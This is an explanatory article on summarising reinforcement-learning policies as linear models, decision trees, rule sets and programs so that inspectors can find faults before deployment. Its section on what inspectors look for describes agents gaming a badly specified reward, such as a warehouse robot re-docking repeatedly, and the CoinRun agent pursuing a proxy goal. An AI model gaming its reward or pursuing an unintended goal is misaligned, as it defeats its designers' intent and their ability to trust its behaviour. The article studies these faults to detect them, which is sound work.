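# Summarising a trained agent's policy for inspection: rules, programs and text compared

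## What is a policy summary, and what is an inspector looking for?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. The agent's policy maps what it observes to the action it takes. A policy summary is a short, readable statement of how the agent behaves across situations. People make them to look for unexpected or undesired behaviour before they deploy the agent. In *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2024) name autonomous driving and medicine as fields where somebody needs to inspect a learned policy before deployment.

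### Agents, rewards and policies

At each time step the agent receives a state, which is a description of its surroundings, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and pays out a reward, a single number. (Sometimes the agent sees only part of the state, and that part is its observation.) One run from start to finish, such as a single game, is an episode. The total reward over an episode is the return, often with later rewards discounted:

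$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. The maze experiments of Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, give a concrete case. Their agent earns +1 for reaching a goal object and −0.1 for every other move, and the episode stops after 200 steps. An agent that reaches the object on its tenth move therefore collects 0.1 before discounting, and a shorter route pays more.

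A policy $\pi$ gives either one action for each state, $\pi(s) = a$, or a probability for each action in a given state, $\pi(a|s)$. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi$. For a robot with 5 per cent of its battery left, continuing to work should have a far lower Q-value than going to the charger.

In a small enough problem, the policy is a table with a row for each state, and anyone can read it. Brown and Young's agents see colour images of 128 by 128 pixels, or 49,152 numbers per observation, so a table would need far too many rows. Developers instead use a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers called weights. An inspector can see every weight, but the network computes each action from all of them together, through many layers of multiplication and addition, and usually no single weight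 stands for a condition like "battery low". Readability depends on a model's size as well as its type. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, treat the usual networks as too complex to interpret, but they also cite Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, who argues that people may find a compact network easier to read than a very deep decision tree.

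### The whole policy or a single decision

Much of the work on explaining agents concerns one decision at a time. Researchers call an explanation of a single decision local, and an account of the agent's overall behaviour global. *Summarizing agent strategies* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2019) illustrates the difference with a medical agent. A local explanation gives the reasons for one prescription to one patient, while a global summary shows which treatment the agent would assign to each of a range of patients. The local explanation usually comes after the decision, whereas the global summary is available beforehand, when an inspector needs it.

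The usual alternative to a written summary is a reel of video clips. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, described an algorithm of that name for choosing the clips. It runs the agent in simulation and computes an importance score for every state along the way:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \min_a Q^\pi(s,a)$$

A large gap between the best and worst actions in a state means that a mistake there would have serious consequences. The algorithm keeps the highest-scoring states and cuts a clip around each to give the viewer context. For agents playing Ms. Pac-Man, Amir and Amir ran 50 simulated games and kept five clips of 40 states each. A variant compares each candidate with the most similar clip already in the summary, to avoid repeating similar scenes. In a user study, viewers of these clips picked the stronger agent more often than viewers of random clips did.

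Clips have the advantage of showing real behaviour, but viewers have to guess the rule behind it. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne point out that nobody knows how viewers do this. They may infer a goal, or a direct link from situation to action. The score can also miss dangerous states, because the Q-values are the agent's own estimates. If the agent has never learned that a state is dangerous, the gap between its Q-values there may be small, and the algorithm will then pass over that state.

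Some researchers reserve the word "summary" for selected examples of an agent's behaviour. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne contrast these with decision trees and lists of coefficients, which in their view describe the decision-making model rather than the behaviour. A wider definition that includes trees, programs and text suits inspection better, because a reader can also use a one-page tree to predict what the agent will do.

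Tree-shaped policies go back at least to Chapman and Kaelbling (1991), in *Input Generalization in Delayed Reinforcement Learning*, whose G algorithm repeatedly split the state space using statistical differences in reward. They wanted an agent to act alike in similar situations, and explanation became a goal later. Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, built a system that lets robots describe their own policies and answer people's questions about them, partly so that non-experts could diagnose faults. HIGHLIGHTS followed in 2018, and in the same year Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2018), in *Agent Strategy Summarization*, posed and named the general problem. The literature has since grown, and Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers on explaining agents of all kinds.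 But *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) still calls the explanation of whole policies a less mature area.

### One behaviour in four forms

In an invented example, a warehouse robot is controlled by a network that has some memory of recent steps. The network sends the robot to the charger when the battery is low, and earlier if the charger is far away. Once the robot has set off, the network does not send it elsewhere until the battery is nearly full. Two features describe the state: the battery level in per cent and the distance to the charger in metres.

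As a linear score:

```
score = 20 + distance - battery
if score > 0: recharge
else:         work
```

As a set of rules with one feature in each test:

```
if battery < 25:                    recharge
elif distance > 15 and battery < 40: recharge
else:                               work
```

As a program:

```
if charging:
    charging = battery < 90
else:
    charging = battery < 20 + distance
action = "recharge" if charging else "work"
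```

Written as a sentence, the policy is "The robot works until its battery runs low, leaves for the charger earlier when it is far away, and stays there until the battery is nearly full."

These four can give different answers. When the working robot is 10 metres from the charger with 28 per cent battery left, the linear score is 2, so it predicts "recharge", as does the program. The rules give "work", because they approximate a sloping boundary with a staircase. An oblique tree, whose tests may combine several features, could match the score exactly with the test `battery - distance < 20`, but that test takes more thought to read. The sentence gives no definite answer, since "low" has no number attached, but it is the only one of the four that a warehouse manager could take in at a glance.

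Real examples can be nearly as short. Kohler and colleagues print a linear policy for MountainCar, a standard exercise in which a car has to rock itself out of a valley. The policy uses the car's position and speed to compute a score for each of three actions, then takes the action with the highest score. Reading it still takes some care. In the first score, the weight on speed is about 30 times the weight on position, but speed never exceeds 0.07 in the units of the exercise, so it matters much less than a comparison of the weights alone would suggest.

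### Surrogates and replacements

Suppose the linear score now controls the warehouse robot. At 20 metres from the charger with 39 per cent charge left, the score is 1 and the robot sets off to recharge. At 10 metres with 35 per cent left, the score has fallen to −5, so the robot turns round and goes back to work, whereas the original network would have kept going. The score adequately describes when the robot sets off, but it fails as a controller.

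It matters whether a readable model is meant to describe a trained agent or replace it. A surrogate describes the agent, which stays in use. A replacement policy is a readable model that people deploy in place of the network. Either can come from distillation, which means training a simpler model to reproduce a trained agent's actions. Distillation often uses DAgger, a procedure that collects the agent's actions in situations the simpler model reaches. A replacement can also be a tree or program trained directly, with no network to copy. Of the 88 works on readable policies that Saulières counts, 34 build surrogates and 54 learn a policy that is readable from the outset. Half of the surrogates are decision trees.

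Surrogates and replacements call for different kinds of trust. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a model fitted to example runs reflects only the states in those runs and may fail in new ones. They add that even a good surrogate only approximates the original policy. An alarming rule in a surrogate is therefore a lead for the inspector to follow up by putting the real agent in that situation. The absence of an alarming rule is even weaker evidence. A replacement is the policy that will run, so the question becomes whether it does the job as well as the network did.

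### What the inspector is looking for

A policy can earn a high average return and still have several kinds of fault. One of the simplest is reliance on the wrong cue. If the warehouse charger always stood under a bright lamp during training, the robot may have learned to head for bright lamps. Brown and Young measured a related effect in mazes. They trained agents to reach an object of a fixed colour and shape, then offered them pairs of other objects. The agents tended to follow shape more than colour, which nobody could have learned from watching them succeed in training. In a tree or a linear model, a cue like the lamp appears as a feature that is irrelevant to the task, provided that it is among the features the model can use.

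Goal misgeneralisation is a subtler fault, in which an agent keeps its skills in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the coin was always at the right-hand end during training. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level. They counted this separately from failures of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports the same result in a replication, and also reports that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to find coins anywhere in the level.

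A proxy goal of this kind survives because it produces much the same behaviour as the intended goal throughout training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows formally that training which approximately maximises average return can leave the proxy in place. It also shows that minimising the worst-case regret (the shortfall from the best achievable return) rules the proxy out in theory, although current methods don't always find a policy that achieves this minimum.

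On the original CoinRun levels, "run to the right" and "run to the coin" predict nearly the same actions. A tree fitted to those levels could use either and score about equally well, so a summary could wrongly give the agent's goal as reaching the coin when it is running to the right. The inspector therefore needs levels where the two goals predict different actions. Behaviour in such unfamiliar levels can still be consistent enough to summarise. Brown and Young tested 108 agents on all 276 pairings of 24 objects, and found that a single score per object correctly predicted which of a pair an agent would reach more often in about 90 per cent of held-out cases. Those scores are a compact summary of what an agent pursues, and obtaining them required tests outside the training mazes.

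Exploitation of a badly specified reward is different, because the training signal is at fault. Suppose the designers reward the warehouse robot for every successful docking. It may learn to dock, back off and dock again repeatedly. This behaviour appears during training and earns a high return, so designers can't detect the problem from the return. A rule such as "if docked and fully charged, back off one metre and dock" would make most designers suspicious.

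An inspector also looks for rare dangerous actions. The robot might behave perfectly until its battery falls below 3 per cent, and then take a short cut down the forklift ramp. Amir and Amir make the same point about cars, noting that people learn very little about what happens when another car swerves into the lane if a summary shows only uninterrupted motorway driving.

### How to compare summaries

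Five criteria follow from all this, and they apply to rules, programs and text alike.

Fidelity is how often a summary predicts the action the agent takes, on a stated set of states. For a set $D$, a policy $\pi$ and a summary $\hat\pi$ it is

$$F_D = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{s \in D} \mathbf{1}[\hat\pi(s) = \pi(s)]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The choice of $D$ does a great deal of work. A fidelity of 99.9 per cent on ordinary working days is compatible with missing the forklift ramp every single time.

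Coverage of rare situations is therefore a separate criterion. An inspector checks whether the summary includes them and whether anyone tested it on them. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne ask for high coverage of the states likely to interest a user, within a length that people will read. These demands conflict, because covering more states makes a summary longer.

Simulatability is how easily a person can work out the agent's action from the summary. Kohler and colleagues, following Lipton, separate the effort of computing one action from the effort of reading the whole policy. A full decision tree ten levels deep contains 1,023 tests, but any one decision uses only ten, so computing an action is easy even though reading the whole tree is tiresome. They estimate human effort by measuring the time a policy takes to compute an action and its size in bytes, after rewriting every policy as plain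 step-by-step Python to make the comparison fair.

A summary is checkable by machine if software can prove that it has a given property in every state, or find a state where the property fails. For example, an inspector may require that the robot never works with its battery below 20 per cent. The linear form can be proved to meet this requirement in one line, because distance is never negative and so a battery below 20 always makes the score positive. The rules and the program also meet it. The sentence cannot be checked until somebody defines "low". If the summary is a surrogate, the proof does not cover the policy that actually drives the robot.

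The last criterion is the human work needed to prepare features. In the warehouse example, battery and distance were already available as features. A robot with a camera supplies pixels instead, and a rule about a single pixel doesn't help an inspector. For their Atari games, Kohler and colleagues used a version that supplies the objects on the screen instead of the raw image, and Saulières describes a surrogate tree whose inputs are the game's characters and objects and their positions. Somebody has to build or choose the translation from raw input to features, and that choice limits what an inspector can find. If the features don't include the forklift ramp, no rule that uses them can mention it.

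## How is a trained agent copied into a linear model, a tree or a set of rules?

Distillation treats copying a policy as an ordinary prediction problem. A developer runs the trained agent, records each state and the action the agent takes there, and fits a simple model that predicts the action from the state. Unlike a human teacher, the agent's network can label as many states as the developer wants. The hard part is choosing which states to record and which mistakes to accept when a model small enough to read can't match the network everywhere.

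### Recording and fitting

The simplest method is behaviour cloning, in which the developer records the agent's behaviour once and fits a model to it once. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) applied this to a team of communicating agents. For each agent, it collected 100,000 state-action pairs over 1,000 episodes, with 50 numbers describing each state, and fitted a decision tree. It then measured the tree's fidelity on 20,000 held-out pairs.

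The tree came from CART, the standard algorithm. CART starts with all the pairs in one group. It tries each feature and each threshold, keeps the test that best separates the recorded actions, and repeats this inside each of the two new groups until it reaches a limit on depth or number of leaves. It never changes an earlier test, so the tree is usually good but not necessarily the best of its size. For a linear policy, Kohler and colleagues used logistic regression, which looks for weights that tend to give the agent's recorded action the highest score.

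A tree that copies well can be too big to read. The trees for the communicating agents had about 1,800 tests each at a depth of 15 and about 4,200 at a depth of 20. The researchers therefore counted which features the tests used most. Distance to the nearest target appeared in 18 per cent of tests, the number of communication links in 12 per cent and distance to the boundary in 9 per cent. An inspector can learn from this count what the tree depends on, but not what the agent does when a target is near.

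*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) shrinks a distilled tree step by step and measures the reward after each cut. A reader can then decide how much reward to give up for a smaller tree. However, pruning by reward can remove a branch that an inspector would want to see, because a branch that handles a rare situation may contribute almost nothing to average reward.

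*ReShap* (2026) also clones from recorded runs. For each state it computes Shapley values, which divide the credit for a decision among the features, and it fits trees, linear regression and logistic regression to the full set of records instead of a few selected states. The argument is that this keeps the surrogate faithful to what the agent does, but that holds only in the region the agent visits. The features come from a neural network that compresses the state, so a tree built on them is readable only if someone can work out what each feature represents.

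### Why a cloned policy drifts

Once a cloned model takes control, its own mistakes carry it into states that the agent never visited. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, saw this in Super Mario Bros. Their expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from some distance away, so the records had no examples of Mario right up against one. The cloned controller sometimes brought him there and left him stuck. Recording more of the expert's play didn't help, because the expert never got into that position.

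The mathematics is short. Suppose an episode lasts $T$ steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the copy differs from the expert with probability $\epsilon$ in the states that the expert visits. If $J$ is the expected total cost, then

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the copy and $\pi^*$ the expert. The square arises because the first mistake can occur at any of $T$ steps and can spoil up to $T$ steps after it. With $T = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the copy would make only 0.1 mistakes per episode on the expert's own path, yet the bound allows an extra cost of 10.

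Some problems really are this bad. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. During training the previous item is always correct. In use it is the model's own last prediction, and the expected number of mistakes is

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

For an error rate of 1 per cent and a sequence of 100 items, the formula gives about 29 mistakes, compared with one if errors were independent. It applies when an error persists until a second error happens to cancel it.

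*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) gives a more recent and more favourable analysis of cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a model for giving a low probability to the expert's action. It proves that the amount of data needed can be independent of the length of the episode, provided that the total payoff stays within a fixed range and the class of candidate policies is not too complex. But the result only concerns how much data is enough, and a tree with 30 leaves may still disagree with the network in some states however much data it gets.

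### DAgger: letting the copy act

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is Ross and colleagues' remedy for drift. It has five steps:

1. Run the trained agent, record its states and actions, and fit a first model.
2. Let that model control the environment for some episodes and record the states it reaches.
3. Feed those states to the trained agent and note the action it would have taken in each.
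4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier ones and refit the model on the whole collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the model that does best in validation.

For Mario, the second step produces states where he is stuck against an obstacle, and the third supplies the actions that free him. An optional refinement lets the expert take some of the actions during step 2, so that a poor early model doesn't fill the records with useless states. When Ross and colleagues halved the expert's share of the actions each round, Mario travelled an average of 3,030 units per stage, compared with 2,980 without the refinement. The stages were about 4,250 units long.

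Their other game was a kart race on a track that floats in space, so that a driver who steers badly falls off. The copy was a linear controller, which computed a steering angle from the colours of a 25 by 19 pixel image, and the expert was a human player. Cloning did not improve with more laps, because the human's laps were all much alike and showed nothing about recovering from a mistake. With DAgger, at one lap per round, the kart almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never after 15. (The controller has a weight for every colour value of every pixel, which is a reminder that "linear" does not always mean readable.)

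DAgger's bound uses the error rate in the states that the copy itself visits. If this is $\epsilon$, then

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. To prove it, imagine that the copy drives for the whole episode, then for all but the last step, then for all but the last two, with the expert finishing each time. Each change swaps a single action. The two policies differ there with probability $\epsilon$ on average, a difference costs at most $u$, and there are $T$ changes in all. With the earlier numbers and $u = 1$, the extra cost is at most 0.1 instead of 10.

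This is an improvement only if the expert can recover from a mistake. When a robot balances a pole on a moving cart and the pole falls, the robot loses all later reward, so $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound is again quadratic. The full guarantee also replaces $\epsilon$ with the average error of the best single model of the chosen type, over all the states collected. This matters for anyone who wants a short summary, because a very small tree may have a large average error that more rounds of DAgger won't remove. Strictly, the guarantee doesn't cover trees, since it relies on a property of the fitting procedure that tree-building algorithms lack. In practice DAgger still works well with trees, and Kohler and colleagues found it clearly better than cloning on standard control exercises and simulated robots.

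Even when a surrogate is used only for inspection and never controls anything, DAgger changes the description it gives by adding states that the agent normally avoids but a slightly clumsier policy reaches. The agent's choices in those states can be revealing, but a small tree has few leaves, and some of them now cover states that the agent hardly ever sees. DAgger also does not target rare events. If no car swerves into the lane in the simulator, none will appear in the records, whether the agent or the surrogate is driving.

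### VIPER: weighting states by what is at stake

DAgger treats every disagreement between copy and agent as equally bad. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, wanted trees small enough for software to check, and thought that a small tree should save its accuracy for the states where a mistake is expensive. Their algorithm, VIPER, gives each state the weight

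$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $V(s)$ is the return the agent expects if it follows its own policy from $s$. For an agent that always takes its highest-valued action, this is the same quantity that HIGHLIGHTS uses to choose video clips.

In an example with two states and two actions each, state A has Q-values of 1.0 and 0.9, so its weight is 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1. State B has Q-values of 1.0 and −1.0, so its weight is 1.0 − (−1.0) = 2.0. A mistake in B loses 20 times as much value as one in A, so B gets 20 times the weight. VIPER runs the DAgger loop, but before each fitting it draws a new training set from the collected pairs, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and uses CART to fit a tree to that set. If 95 of the collected states are like A and 5 are like B, the B states make up about 51 per cent of the new training set.

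If the agent goes left in all the A states and right in all the B states, a tree too small to tell them apart has to choose one action for both. "Always left" agrees with the agent in 95 per cent of states and loses 5 × 2.0 = 10 in total. "Always right" agrees in 5 per cent and loses 95 × 0.1 = 9.5, so VIPER narrowly favours it. Bastani and colleagues construct a more extreme case, a corridor in which the agent walks left and, one step before the end, turns down to collect a prize. Always going left matches the agent in every state but one and earns nothing, while always going right differs from the agent almost everywhere but reaches another prize that is only slightly smaller.

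This way of choosing is right for a replacement policy but more doubtful for a surrogate, because an inspector who reads "always right" gets a false picture of the agent's everyday behaviour. The weights also have the same weakness as the HIGHLIGHTS score, since both rely on the agent's own estimates. Many agents don't compute Q-values, and for these Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability that the agent gives to each action. With two possible actions, the weight is about 4.6 if the agent is 99 per cent sure of one of them and zero if it is evenly divided. In effect this measures the agent's confidence, which can be high even when the agent is wrong about what matters.

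Bastani and colleagues report that VIPER produced much smaller trees than DAgger when distilling an agent that played the Atari game Pong perfectly. The trees used the position and motion of the ball and paddle as features. The smallest VIPER tree to reach the perfect score of 21 had 769 nodes, against 7,967 for DAgger. For a score of 20, the figures were 127 and 3,459.

A later attempt did not reproduce the advantage. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) presents INTERPRETER, which distils agents into tree-shaped Python programs, and tests it with and without VIPER's weights. On the standard Atari version of Pong, trees with the same number of nodes scored about the same on average with and without the weights. Kohler and colleagues offer three possible reasons. Their Atari agents were trained with PPO,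 which yields no Q-values, so they used the logarithmic substitute for the weights. Their trees were oblique, with tests on the difference between two features. They also limited the number of leaves, whereas Bastani and colleagues had limited the depth. With a cap on leaves, CART has to place each split where it helps most, which may already provide part of the benefit of the weights.

Until somebody separates the three explanations, the tenfold saving is a result about one version of Pong and one kind of tree.

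DAgger and VIPER both need an agent that the developer can consult at any time. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, work from a fixed set of recorded runs instead. They fit a linear surrogate that has to imitate the agent's action probabilities, and add a term for the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the agent's average choice in that state. Their motivating case is a trading agent. At most moments it hardly matters whether the agent buys, and a simple copy has to get the few large price movements right. They derive the method from a lower bound on the copy's return:

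$$J_I - J_E \ge \mathbb{A} - \frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)^3}\,\lVert \Pi_I - \Pi_E \rVert_\infty^2$$

$J$ is the return, so higher is better. $I$ marks the interpretable copy and $E$ the expert. $\mathbb{A}$ is the copy's expected advantage, and the last factor measures how far apart the two policies are. For a discount factor of 0.99, the constant in front of that factor is 495,000, so the bound is numerically very weak. It is still a reason to combine the two terms, and Dispoto and colleagues report that the combination can beat plain cloning, particularly in trading.

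### Reading a linear policy

The MountainCar policy that Kohler and colleagues printed in their 2025 comparison is short enough to work through by hand. Its three scores are:

```
left    =  0.969*position - 30.830*velocity + 0.575
no_push = -0.205*position + 22.592*velocity - 0.630
right   = -0.763*position +  8.237*velocity + 0.054
```

A negative velocity means that the car is moving left. At position −0.5, close to the bottom of the valley, the scores are:

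| Velocity | Left | No push | Right | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.091 | −0.528 | 0.436 | right |
| 0.02 | −0.526 | −0.076 | 0.600 | right |
| −0.02 | 0.707 | −0.979 | 0.271 | left |

The car pushes in whatever direction it is already moving, and pushes right when it is at rest. Setting the left and right scores equal gives the general rule that left beats right when the velocity is below 0.044 × position + 0.013. On the left-hand slope, at position −1.0, the car keeps pushing left only while it climbs faster than about 0.031, and then pushes right. On the right-hand slope, at position 0, it pushes left to go back down for another run if its velocity falls below 0.013.

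The same algebra shows that the car stops pushing when it moves right fast enough. The threshold is about 0.067 at the valley floor and 0.032 at position 0.4, just short of the flag. This is harmless, since a car at that speed will reach the flag anyway. Somebody watching a video could easily miss this behaviour, but it took only a few lines of arithmetic to find.

### Trees with linear models at the leaves

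A single linear formula is often too crude, and a tree with one fixed answer per leaf may need thousands of leaves to approximate a slope. *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees* (Liu, Schulte and colleagues, 2018) combines the two. In a linear model U-tree, the tests divide the states into regions, and each leaf holds a linear formula for its region. Each action has its own tree, whose formulas predict that action's Q-value. To choose an action in a given state, one follows each tree to a leaf, evaluates the formula there, and picks the action with the highest result.

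The tree grows while the trained agent plays. The algorithm sends each new state down to a leaf and adjusts that leaf's weights to reduce the squared error between its prediction and the network's Q-value. When adjusting the weights no longer reduces the error much, the algorithm tries possible tests for splitting the leaf and keeps the one that leaves the Q-values on each side least spread out. The new leaves start with their parent's weights, which tends to keep neighbouring formulas similar.

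Liu and colleagues compared their trees with others on MountainCar, where every step costs 1 and a return of −200 means that the car never reached the flag:

| Copy | Mean error in Q-value | Leaves | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| M5, linear leaves | 0.183 | 240 | −179 |
| M5, constant leaves | 0.265 | 780 | −200 |
| CART | 0.284 | 1,772 | −157 |
| Linear model U-tree, from training records | 0.467 | 621 | −155 |
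| Linear model U-tree, from the finished agent's play | 0.475 | 453 | −150 |
| Original network | | | −126 |

Trees built with M5, an older algorithm, came closest to the network's Q-values but performed worse at driving than the U-trees. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the data, which came from the whole of the agent's training, including its clumsy early stages. M5 fitted all the records equally, whereas the U-tree fitted the most recent play more closely. Average error can also mislead for a simpler reason. When two actions have nearly equal Q-values, a tiny error can reverse their order, while a large error may leave the order unchanged if the values are far apart.

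A tree with 453 leaves is too large to read in full, so Liu and colleagues picked out typical leaves. In one, the car is moving slowly up the left-hand slope and the best action is to push right. In another, it is climbing the same slope faster and the best action is to keep pushing left. The nine-number linear policy above has the same pattern. On Flappy Bird, where the input is an 80 by 80 image, the trees tested individual pixels, so the researchers had to highlight the influential pixels on the screen to make sense of the trees.

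A related tree, trained by trial and error with no network to copy, earned 21 on the pole-balancing exercise, against 148 for the best U-tree and 176 for the network. In 2018, copying a network was much easier than training a tree directly. *SPOT* (2025) nevertheless argues for optimising a tree directly for return, because a copy reproduces its teacher's behaviour and earlier direct methods didn't guarantee finding the best tree. A tree trained this way is a replacement policy, so an inspector can't use it to learn about an already trained network.

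### Rules for a lava gridworld

A rule set lists conditions under which the agent takes an action, without arranging them in a tree. McCarthy, Nair and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Boolean Decision Rules for Reinforcement Learning Policy Summarisation* on an agent that has to reach a goal on a 5 by 5 grid without stepping into lava. Stepping into lava ends the episode with a reward of −1, while reaching the goal earns up to 1.9, depending on how direct the route was. The agent's network takes an image of the whole grid as input, and the agent can go forward, turn left or turn right.

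The researchers trained the agent three times from different random starting points and ran each version on 500 unfamiliar grids, which gave 1,500 episodes. At every step they recorded the action and whether each square in a 3 by 2 block in front of the agent was lava, wall, goal or empty. They then fitted Boolean decision rules, which have the form "this condition, or that one, or these two together", with a penalty for complexity. The method can only separate two classes, so they used one set of rules to predict whether the agent would go forward or turn, then another to predict the direction of the turn.

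The agents succeeded in 97 per cent of episodes. The rules predicted forward or turn with 80 per cent accuracy, and left or right with 84 per cent. For each rule, McCarthy and colleagues also counted how often the agent did what the rule predicted:

| Predicted action | Condition | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Turn | Lava ahead | 99% |
| Turn | Wall ahead | 58% |
| Turn right | Wall on the left | 88% |
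| Turn right | Goal on the right | 100% |
| Turn right | Lava ahead and diagonally ahead on the right | 85% |
| Turn right | Lava ahead, empty diagonally ahead on the right, empty on the left | 69% |

The rule "If there is lava ahead, turn" matches the agent's behaviour in 99 per cent of cases, but in the other 1 per cent the agent walked into the lava, so the rule could falsely reassure an inspector. The failures an inspector is looking for are among the exceptions, and the rule doesn't show when those happen. The useful next step is to collect every state in which the agent and the rule disagree and look for what those states have in common.

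The wall rule is worth investigating despite its poor score. In 42 per cent of the steps with a wall ahead, the agent tried to walk into it. Some of the failed episodes ended because the agent got stuck until time ran out, and if it spent dozens of steps pushing at a wall, each step would count as a disagreement with the rule. The figure may therefore come from a few bad episodes (3 per cent of 1,500 is 45) rather than a general habit. The table doesn't show which explanation is right, but replaying the episodes would.

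The 80 per cent accuracy also makes the rules look better than they are. McCarthy and colleagues give an F1-score of 62 per cent for the same stage. If this score refers to turns, it combines the share of predicted turns that were real with the share of real turns that the rules predicted. Together, the two figures would imply that the rules correctly predicted a turn on about 16 per cent of steps and were wrong on 20 per cent. Both rules for turning require lava or a wall ahead, so they miss every turn on open floor, such as a turn towards a goal off to one side. The rules also used only six squares, while the network received the whole grid as input, so two positions can be identical in those squares but call for different actions.

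The researchers also pooled the records of all three trained agents before fitting the rules, so the rules describe a mixture of their policies. If one agent had a dangerous habit and the other two did not, the habit would show up only as slightly lower agreement. An inspector should fit a separate set of rules to the agent that will be deployed.

McCarthy and colleagues suggest feeding the rules back to the agent as constraints. The agent sometimes breaks the rule against going forward when there is lava ahead, and a filter enforcing that rule would have prevented every death by lava in this experiment.

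### Rules with variables

Boolean rules become clumsy when a scene contains many similar objects. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* uses a technique that copes better with this. Inductive logic programming searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples, and its rules can contain variables. The main example is a simulated car that has to cross a road junction by slowing down, speeding up or holding its speed. Its network receives six numbers for each of up to fifteen vehicles, or 90 in all. A tree built on these would need separate tests for each vehicle. An invented rule in the notation of the paper covers them all at once:

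```
slower :- obs_is_crossing(V), obs_is_close(V, 20).
```

This means "slow down if any vehicle V is crossing and is less than 20 metres away".

The researchers first write the vocabulary by hand. For the junction, they chose six predicates, such as whether a vehicle is in the same lane or directly in front. They translate each recorded state into these terms, then mark the action the agent took as one the rules must produce and the other actions as ones the rules must not produce. The program ILASP then searches for the shortest set of rules that satisfies these examples. According to the resulting rules, the fully trained car adjusts its speed mainly to its distance from crossing vehicles and speeds up only when none is in the way.

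All six predicates depend only on positions, while the network also receives every vehicle's velocity. The driving these rules describe sounds sensible and may be, but rules built from these predicates could not show whether the car ignored a fast-approaching lorry because it was still far away, or braked too hard for slow ones.

The paper scores each rule by its activation rate, which is how often the rule's condition held when the agent took the rule's action. McCarthy and colleagues' agreement instead measures how often the agent took the action when the condition held. The difference matters for inspection because a rule that recommended slowing down in every state would have an activation rate of 100 per cent. Similarly, if the agent stepped into lava and died, the activation rate of "if there is lava ahead, turn" would not change, because it counts only the steps on which the agent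 turned.

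## What does writing the policy as a program add?

A tree or rule set picks an action by applying yes-or-no tests to the current features. A programmatic policy, which is written as code, can also do arithmetic, remember earlier observations, repeat a step as often as needed, and name a piece of behaviour so that other code can call it.

### A steering controller in one line

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, searched automatically for programs to drive a simulated racing car. One of the steering programs they found looks like this in Python notation:

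```
steer = -0.97*pos[-1] - 0.05*sum(pos[-5:]) + 49.98*(pos[-2] - pos[-1])
```

Here `pos` lists the car's recent positions across the track, with 0 at the centre. `pos[-1]` is the latest reading and `pos[-2]` the one before. The code is a PID controller, which reacts to the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. When the car's position is positive, a negative result steers it back towards the centre.

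Three cars can all be at position 0.10 and need different steering:

| Recent movement | Steering |
|---|---|
| Holding steady at 0.10 | −0.12 |
| Drifting outwards by 0.01 per reading | −0.62 |
| Returning to the centre by 0.01 per reading | +0.37 |

In the last case the controller already steers the other way, so the car doesn't overshoot the centre. A tree whose only input is the current position has to output the same steering for all three cars.

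Giving the tree the last two positions makes the right answer possible but not short. Suppose that steering runs from −1 to 1 and that the tree has to stay within 0.05 of the formula. With one position per test, it needs roughly 80,000 leaves, even without the small term for accumulated error. An oblique tree that can test the difference between the two positions still needs about 1,500. (This estimate divides the area in which the formula gives values between −1 and 1 by the largest rectangle in which it varies by no more than 0.1.)

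A linear policy over the last five positions could match the line exactly, with weights of −51.00, 49.93, −0.05, −0.05 and −0.05 from the latest reading to the oldest. But few readers would guess from those numbers that the car mostly responds to drift, which the program shows as a separate term.

### Searching for a program that can drive

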